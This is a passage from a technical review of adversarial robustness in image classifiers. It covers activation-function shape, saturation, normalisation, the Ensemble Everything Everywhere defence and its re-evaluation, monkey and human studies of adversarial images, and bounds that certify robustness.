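| 1 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 0.91 |

At high contrast, the group is eleven times as sensitive to the pattern as to the contrast. An attacker wants to change the pattern, and the gradient for doing so remains usable. Normalisation should therefore not mask gradients or offer much protection. In a dim or uniform patch, it could even help the attacker, because dividing by a small number enlarges any perturbation.

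*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) used normalisation in a model of the retina and lateral geniculate nucleus. The model has two pathways, named after the midget and parasol ganglion cells of the retina. In both, a first layer subtracts the average brightness of the surroundings and divides by it, which makes the output largely independent of the lighting. Fixed filters then compare the centre of each small area with its surround. The midget pathway compares colours, while the parasol pathway ignores colour and has an extra layer that divides by the local contrast. As in recordings from real cells, the parasol responses rise more steeply at low contrast and saturate more than the midget responses.

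Piper and colleagues tested this front-end on a smaller version of ImageNet, both alone and together with the V1 model from VOneNet. The table gives the gain in accuracy on corrupted images as a percentage of the ordinary network's accuracy.

| Front-end | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 model | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina model | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The retina model reduced clean accuracy by 1% to 4% in relative terms. The gains from the two stages partly add up, which makes sense if one removes differences in lighting and contrast and the other removes differences in exact position. But these tests used corrupted images, not attacks. Fog and dim light mostly change brightness and contrast, which normalisation discounts. Piper and colleagues leave adding neural noise to future work, and noise gave VOneNet most of its resistance to attack.

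### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that a biologically inspired defence reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. The best published results at the time were 73.7% and 42.7%, both from models that used adversarial training.

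Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from the idea that people never classify a single still picture. The eye constantly makes tiny movements called microsaccades, and larger jumps bring different parts of a scene into sharp focus. They imitated this by giving the network four versions of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with its own random noise, shift, and changes in contrast and colour.

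The second part of the defence uses the hidden layers. When an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still represent a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on each layer and combined the classifiers' predictions.

Averaging the votes would let an attacker win by fooling one layer very strongly, so they devised a rule called CrossMax. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and finally takes the median, or for layers of a single network the third-highest score, for each class. Suppose three layers score an attacked image as follows:

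| | Dog | Car | Dog after subtraction | Car after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 20 | −19 | 0 |
| Average | 3.3 | 7.7 | | |
| Median | | | 0 | −2 |

The average says car and the median says dog. (The second subtraction changes nothing here, because the highest score for each class is already zero.)

The rule also makes gradient attacks harder. The output for each class depends on one layer's score at a time, so the gradient passes through that layer alone. As the attacker changes the image, a different layer takes its place and the gradient changes direction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a game of cat and mouse and consider it an advantage.

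In their own results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, AutoAttack's running count put accuracy at 44.5%, but when they fed the attacked images back into the network, it classified 64.1% correctly. Many of the adversarial examples had apparently worked only for one draw of the random noise, so the attack had not accounted for the randomness.

As a further argument for the defence, they showed that optimising a blank image so that the network would assign it to a given class produced features a person could recognise. They proposed that a network whose adversarial perturbations look meaningful to people will also be robust.

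### Two evaluations and a bug

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255. But each round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so over 20 rounds the changes could add up to 160/255 per pixel, which is more than enough to turn any picture grey.

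Fort found the error in December while trying to reproduce the attack, and the group confirmed it. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) shows one of the images, with a plainly visible change of 83/255.

In the corrected evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with its official code, measured its robustness on 100 images and improved their PGD attack in stages. The paper also includes results from a second group that had been testing the defence independently.

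| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Gradient from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient also averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and the second group's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Apart from the first step, the largest improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from computing the gradient on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores. The attack then used the resulting images against the real defence. Brendel and Bethge had done much the same with a low-gain copy of the saturated network.

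In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Jordan tested CrossMax alone by using it to combine separate networks. Adversarial examples computed against the ordinary average of those networks reduced accuracy from about 77% to about 2%, so CrossMax had mainly masked the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack itself. They replaced the network's last layer with one built so that every image had an adversarial example within the budget, then ran the original attack code on it. The attack found one for only 60% of the images, so the original evaluation can't support a claim of robustness.

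The defence still kept more than 10% accuracy under attack on both datasets, while an ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero. Fort reports a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. Both results are far below those of adversarial training. The network was fragile even though the perturbations against it looked meaningful, so their appearance is poor evidence of robustness.

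### How sensitive are neurons in a monkey's cortex?

All these defences are based on the assumption that biological neurons are less sensitive to adversarial perturbations than artificial ones. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured the sensitivity of biological neurons by recording from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the object-recognition pathway.

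Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, so they attacked a model of it:

1. Fit a network to predict how each site responds to images.
2. Use PGD on the network to find the small change to an image that should alter a site's response the most.
3. Show the monkey the original and altered images, each for a tenth of a second, and record the responses.
4. Refit the network to the new data, and repeat the next day with new images.

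After six days, the smallest perturbations changed the responses 2.7 times as much as they had on the second day. For each site they computed

$$\tilde{s}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \big| r(x) - r(x+\delta) \big| \Big],$$

where $r$ is the site's response and $\sigma$ is how much that response normally varies from one image to another. Dividing by $\sigma$ makes it possible to compare spikes per second with the output of an artificial unit.

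The sites in IT were about ten times less sensitive than units in the last hidden layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. These comparisons understate the sensitivity of the monkey's neurons, because PGD had full access to the artificial networks, whereas the attacks on the brain relied on an imperfect model.

Some of the perturbations were tiny. People barely notice one with a Euclidean length of 1, which is less than the change needed to turn one black pixel white. At a length of about 4, a perturbation could make a site respond to an image from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its most preferred category. At 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for preferred images. Random noise of the same size changed responses much less, and Guo and colleagues think this is why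 neuroscientists had overlooked the effect.

These recordings also bear on the idea behind saturated networks, because IT neurons that spent most of their time on a plateau would not respond to small changes in the image. At every site, the response shifted more as the perturbation grew, and the same was true around most of the individual images tested. Any saturation along the visual pathway therefore doesn't make these neurons insensitive. This doesn't refute Nayebi and Ganguli's claim about dendrites, because single branches could be saturated while the cell as a whole is not.

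Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, object that robust single neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. The brain probably represents an object through the joint activity of many neurons, but Guo and colleagues designed each perturbation to change the response at only one site. They did not show that the monkey mistook a dog for anything else. Testing that would require attacking the animal's decision and measuring its behaviour.

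### People shown adversarial images

In *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (2019), volunteers in a brain scanner categorised images, and adversarial noise did not affect their answers. The scans suggested that early visual cortex represented the noise differently without the volunteers being aware of it.

People are less reliable when they have little time. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that perturbations computed on convolutional networks caused people to make more errors on briefly shown images. To test whether the perturbations did more than make the images harder to see, the experiment included a condition in which both available answers were wrong. The perturbations made people more likely to choose the class the attack was aimed at. According to Vuyyuru and colleagues, this effect arose partly because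 the attacked networks had been made to sample images as the retina does.

Attacks tailored to primates work much better. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), such attacks changed people's judgement more than half the time in each of three tasks: making a human face look like a monkey's, a monkey's face look like a human's, and noise look like a human face. The noise task was the easiest, perhaps because people readily see faces in noise and the instructions had mentioned faces. Adversarial images made for convolutional networks were generally ineffective on both people and monkey neurons.

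The choice of network also makes a large difference. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), people sorted images into nine categories online, and small perturbations computed on networks trained to be robust strongly disrupted their judgements. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that, among models of the brain, networks trained this way share the brain's sensitive directions around an image, while standard networks don't.

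Fort saw something similar when he showed a lecture audience two CIFAR-100 images that his own attack had altered by at most 8/255. Most people chose the same labels as the network, calling the house a road and the sea a mountain. This is only an anecdote, with two very small pictures and a short list of answers, but it raises a problem with the budget, because the network has not made a mistake if people see a road too.

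All of these experiments on people are transfer attacks, and those that used ordinary networks mostly failed. The attacks fooled people more often when the substitute network more closely resembled human vision. Measured human accuracy on adversarial images is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under a white-box attack. No one has yet been able to run such an attack on people, so the size of the gap is unknown.

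## 2020 to 2026: what activation shape changes under strong attacks

The shape of the activation function might still affect robust accuracy when masking is excluded and the attacker has usable gradients. The best evidence comes from experiments that adversarially train networks that differ only in their activation function. The best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 was 73.7% in August 2024. The networks in this section are mostly small and score between 43% and 55%, so their results are useful for comparing activation functions with one another.

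### Better gradients for the training attack

In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Cihang Xie and colleagues found that smooth activation functions made adversarially trained networks more robust than ReLU did. They recommended improving gradients rather than hiding them. According to Yu, Su and Zhu in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Xie and colleagues attributed the added robustness to better gradients when generating adversarial examples for training.

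PGD assumes that the gradient at the current image will still be roughly right after a small step. The derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a unit whose input moves from −0.05 to 0.05 changes from passing nothing back to passing everything back. The softplus function,

$$f_\alpha(z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1+e^{\alpha z}),$$

is a ReLU with a rounded corner. With $\alpha = 10$, its derivative over the same interval rises only from 0.38 to 0.62. The attack therefore gets a more reliable direction and finds more damaging examples, and the network learns to resist those. An attacker at test time benefits from the smoother gradients too, so any gain in robust accuracy has to come from the trained network itself. k-winners-take-all had the reverse effect, because its jumps weakened the training attack.

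Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. Yu, Su and Zhu used an adversarial training method called DAJAT to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of several activation functions, then tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Activation function | Largest second derivative | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
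| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Softplus, tuned | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Swish, tuned | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

GELU, Mish and Swish are smooth functions that resemble ReLU but dip slightly below zero for negative inputs. ELU matches ReLU for positive inputs and levels off at −1 for negative ones. Of these four, only GELU beat ReLU, by 0.3 points.

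### How sharply the function should bend

Yu, Su and Zhu propose that robustness depends on how sharply the function bends, which they measure by its largest second derivative. They used a family of three functions with an adjustable parameter $\alpha$. The first is softplus. Multiplying its derivative by $z$ gives the second, an adjustable Swish,

$$\frac{z}{1+e^{-\alpha z}},$$

and repeating the operation gives the third. All three bend most at zero, where their second derivatives are $\alpha/4$, $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha$.

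At the same $\alpha$, the three functions gave quite different robust accuracies. When robust accuracy was plotted against the largest second derivative, the three curves nearly overlapped up to a value of about 15. Robust accuracy was highest between 4 and 10 and fell on either side of that range. The same range was best for a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, for two other adversarial training methods, and for CIFAR-100.

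The gain of about three points over ReLU and GELU is based on one training run per setting. However, the third function scored 54.49% at a second derivative of 7, within 0.3 points of the other two, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Gradient masking is also an unlikely explanation, since the functions are close to ReLU in shape and were tested with AutoAttack.

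The second derivative doesn't explain every result in the table. ELU has a larger second derivative than GELU but scored almost nine points lower, perhaps because of its behaviour at negative inputs. The paper also lists Mish's second derivative as 0.362, but differentiating the function gives about 0.64. With the corrected value, robust accuracy rises with the second derivative across Swish, Mish and GELU.

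### Why the bend might matter

The paper's explanation for the best range is that too little bending leaves the network nearly linear and limits what it can represent, while too much makes the loss change sharply when the weights change.

The first reason can't be right as a statement about what the network can represent. For all three functions,

$$f_\alpha(z) = \frac{1}{\alpha} f_1(\alpha z).$$

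Multiplying each unit's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ gives a network that uses $f_1$ and computes exactly the same outputs. A different $\alpha$ therefore changes where training starts and which solutions it tends to reach, but the network can still represent the same functions. The same exchange between gain and weights let the saturation penalty fall without moving any decision boundary.

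For the second reason, Yu, Su and Zhu differentiate the loss twice with respect to each weight. In a network with one hidden layer, output $f$, target $y$ and squared-error loss $J$, the result for the weight $W_{ij}$ from input $x_j$ to hidden unit $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial W_{ij}^2} = \big(v_i\,\sigma'(z_i)\,x_j\big)^2 + (f-y)\,v_i\,\sigma''(z_i)\,x_j^2,$$

where $v_i$ is the weight from the unit to the output and $\sigma$ is the activation function. A function that bends more sharply can enlarge the second term. They took the root mean square of this quantity over all the weights of a ResNet-18 and found that it was smallest when the activation function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, the range that gave the best robustness.

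The match is suggestive, but they measured these networks after ordinary training, not adversarial training. The measure also depends on how the weights are scaled. If the rewriting above multiplies a weight by $\alpha$, the second derivative with respect to that weight is divided by $\alpha^2$, although the network's outputs and adversarial examples stay the same.

### A softplus with a ceiling

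An earlier proposal from the same group, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, combined a smooth bend with saturation. Its function is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1+e^{-\alpha z}) + z,$$

with $z$ first clipped to the range from $-\gamma/\alpha$ to $\gamma/\alpha$. The formula is softplus written differently, so the clipping is what distinguishes it. Beyond the upper limit the function is flat, like the bounded ReLU of 2017. The experiments fixed $\gamma$ at about 66.7, which puts the ceiling at about 6.7 for $\alpha = 10$ and at 0.67 for $\alpha = 100$.

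The paper reports that, after adversarial training, networks with its activation function are more accurate under AutoAttack than those with ReLU, GELU or Swish. It explains the gain through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Its upper bound on this complexity falls as $\alpha$ rises. Such a bound limits the gap between performance on training data and new data, but does not measure an image's distance from the decision boundary.

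With clipping, the largest slope is $1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$, which is only about $10^{-29}$ below 1 for $\gamma = 66.7$, although part of the argument is that clipping keeps the slope below 1. The 2026 study's softplus has no ceiling and still scored 3.2 points more than ReLU, so the smooth bend may account for much of the benefit.

### Rescaling the activations

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, kept the activation functions and added a small module, A3, that rescales their outputs late in the network. It works in four steps:

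1. Average each channel over the image, and use learned weights to assign the channels to two groups.
2. Compute the ratio $r = \ln(1+s_2)/\ln(1+s_1)$, where $s_1$ is the total size of all activations and $s_2$ the total in the first group.
3. Set the scaling factor $c$ to $r$ for the first group and $1-r$ for the second.
4. Multiply each channel by $1-c$ to attenuate it, or by $1+c$ to amplify it.

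The network makes its predictions with the attenuated activations, and training uses the amplified ones as an example of what to avoid. One loss term trains the attenuated version to make smaller errors than the amplified version, and another trains it to give similar outputs on clean and adversarial images.

Gonçalves and colleagues knew that k-winners-take-all had masked its gradients, so they made the grouping differentiable. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, including a test in which they switched the scaling off after training.

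| Network | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, scaling off | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, scaling on | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Training with A3 raised accuracy by 2.4 points under both attacks, even with the scaling off. Switching the scaling on added another 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the apparent benefit of scaling at test time therefore comes from making PGD less effective, which is possible because even a differentiable operation can give an attacker a poor direction.

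The smaller gain also appeared in other settings. With standard adversarial training, A3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.2% to 51.6% with the larger WideResNet-34-10, and from 21.3% to 24.4% with the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Without A3, replacing the ResNet-18 with the WideResNet added 3.9 points on CIFAR-10. The formula for the channel groups also includes random noise. If that noise stays on at test time, an attack that averages over it might lower A3's accuracy.

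### A comparison that favoured ReLU

In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) compared ReLU with ten other activation functions and concluded that ReLU was usually the best. They trained a modified ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples, noisy images and softened labels, then measured robust accuracy with FGSM at 8/255. One of the ten, HardTanh, is a straight line clipped at −1 and 1, so it saturates completely in both directions.

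| Activation function | Clean, fixed learning rate | FGSM, fixed learning rate | Clean, falling learning rate | FGSM, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.08% | 67.96% | 80.90% | 50.67% |
| Softplus | 79.39% | 49.72% | 74.92% | 58.86% |
| GELU | 80.27% | 38.25% | 81.86% | 37.54% |
| HardTanh | 72.56% | 58.54% | 69.22% | 47.55% |

ReLU's lead depends on the training schedule. When the learning rate fell during training, four functions, including softplus, scored higher than ReLU under FGSM.

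A larger problem is that the comparison used only FGSM, and defences can rank differently under a stronger attack. When Gonçalves and colleagues tested CIFS, an earlier module that suppresses some channels, it raised accuracy from 56.96% to 57.34% under FGSM but lowered it from 44.28% to 43.65% under AutoAttack.

Dang and colleagues also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than three times the attack budget, to the test images, because noise can disrupt a carefully chosen perturbation. With a falling learning rate, adding noise in both training and testing raised ReLU's accuracy under FGSM from 47.05% to 55.95%. A proper test of this defence would average the attack's gradients over the noise.

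Two other results suggest that the attacks were unreliable. In a shorter training run, the HardTanh network scored 59.18% on clean images and 59.09% under FGSM. An attack on a saturated network with zero gradients would give this result, but the paper doesn't say whether the gradients were zero. A related experiment combined ReLU networks trained on ten separate parts of the data. The combined networks scored 66.23% on clean images, 51.51% under FGSM and 77% under PGD. FGSM, a single-step attack, lowered accuracy more than PGD did, which is a common warning sign of an unreliable attack. Accuracy under PGD was even higher than on clean images, perhaps because the attacks used different test images.

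These problems weaken the case for ReLU, but not the evidence that smooth functions bring small gains under AutoAttack. ReLU and GELU were practically equal under AutoAttack but 30 points apart in Dang and colleagues' fixed-rate test.

### Random networks with almost any activation function

Changing the activation function doesn't protect a network with random weights, as Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, proved. Their simplest case is a network with $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units,

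$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x),$$

that classifies $x$ by the sign of $f(x)$. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/d$ in each $w_i$ and $1/m$ in the $a_i$, and the input $x$ is fixed and has length $\sqrt d$. The activation function must be continuous, must not be constant, and must have a derivative almost everywhere. The derivative must itself be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial.

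The attack takes one step along the gradient,

$$x' = x - s\,\mathrm{sign}(f(x))\,\nabla f(x).$$

As $d$ and $m$ grow, for a suitable step size $s$, the probability that the step changes the sign of $f$ approaches 1, while the step's length relative to $x$ approaches zero. The output and the gradient are both typically of order 1, so a step whose length barely grows with $d$ is enough to change the sign. A step of length 3 is 11% of the length of an input with 784 entries, but 1% of the length of one with 90,000 entries.

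Earlier proofs showed that random networks are nearly linear in every direction around an input. Montanari and Wu need near-linearity only along the gradient, so their proof covers activation functions with kinks and networks of any width. They also prove a version for deeper networks. Their result supports a weak form of the 2014 linearity explanation, in which a network can consist of many different pieces and still respond almost linearly in the direction the attacker chooses.

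Sigmoid (with any fixed gain), tanh, the tent function and the bounded ReLU all meet the theorem's conditions, but step functions and JumpReLU don't because they have jumps. Each unit in the random network receives a standard Gaussian input, so at a gain of 100, about 96% of the units have a derivative below 0.007. The theorem still applies, but it doesn't establish how many inputs the network needs before the attack works at that gain. It also uses the exact gradient, which a computer might round to zero.

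Montanari and Wu describe one way a network can avoid adversarial examples. If its activation function is zero for all inputs below 1 and the image vector is much shorter than $\sqrt d$, every hidden unit stays on the flat part of the function, and a small perturbation doesn't change the output. But the output is then zero for every such image, so the network can't distinguish between them.

The theorem describes networks before training changes their weights, so it doesn't rule out that adversarial training or a saturation penalty could produce a robust network. Montanari and Wu mention a result showing that trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer are fragile if the number of training examples is at most about $\sqrt d$. For MNIST that would be 28 images, far fewer than networks are normally trained on.

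### From a slope to a guarantee

As in the example with 100 inputs, a guarantee needs a limit on the slope over the whole permitted region, not just at the image. Let $g(x)$ be the lead of the correct class over another class, and suppose that the absolute values of the entries of $\nabla g$ add up to at most $L$ everywhere within the budget. Then

$$g(x+\delta) \ge g(x) - \epsilon L \quad \text{whenever } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

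If $\epsilon L$ is smaller than the lead over every other class, no adversarial example exists within the budget.

Saturation could give real protection here. Suppose that every hidden sigmoid unit in two networks has an input of 5 for some image. The absolute weights into each unit add up to 8 in one network and 80 in the other, because training has raised the second network's gain. In both networks, the absolute weights from the hidden units to $g$ add up to 3, $g$ is 0.9, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.1.

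| | Moderate weights | High gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid derivative at the image | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| Possible inputs to the unit | 4.2 to 5.8 | −3 to 13 |
| Largest derivative in that range | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| Largest change in the unit's output | 0.008 | 0.946 |
| Limit on the change in $g$ | 0.024 | 2.84 |

The units in both networks are equally saturated at the image, but only the network with moderate weights is guaranteed to keep $g$ above 0.87, because its units can't leave the plateau. In the high-gain network, the attacker can push a unit across the steep part of the activation function. The calculation doesn't prove that this network has an adversarial example, because it assumes the worst case for every unit at once, and there may be no single image that produces all of them.

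The sigmoid always rises with its input, so evaluating it at the two ends of the input range gives the exact range of a unit's output. The same method works for tanh, since $\tanh(z) = 2\sigma(2z)-1$. In a deep network, the output ranges of one layer become the input ranges of the next. Treating the units as independent makes these ranges wider than necessary, and the excess can grow with each layer until the limit on $g$ is too loose to guarantee anything. Tighter methods enclose each curve between two straight lines, which lets them account for how the units vary together. The lines fit the curve closely when a unit stays on one plateau, and less closely when its possible inputs span the steep part.
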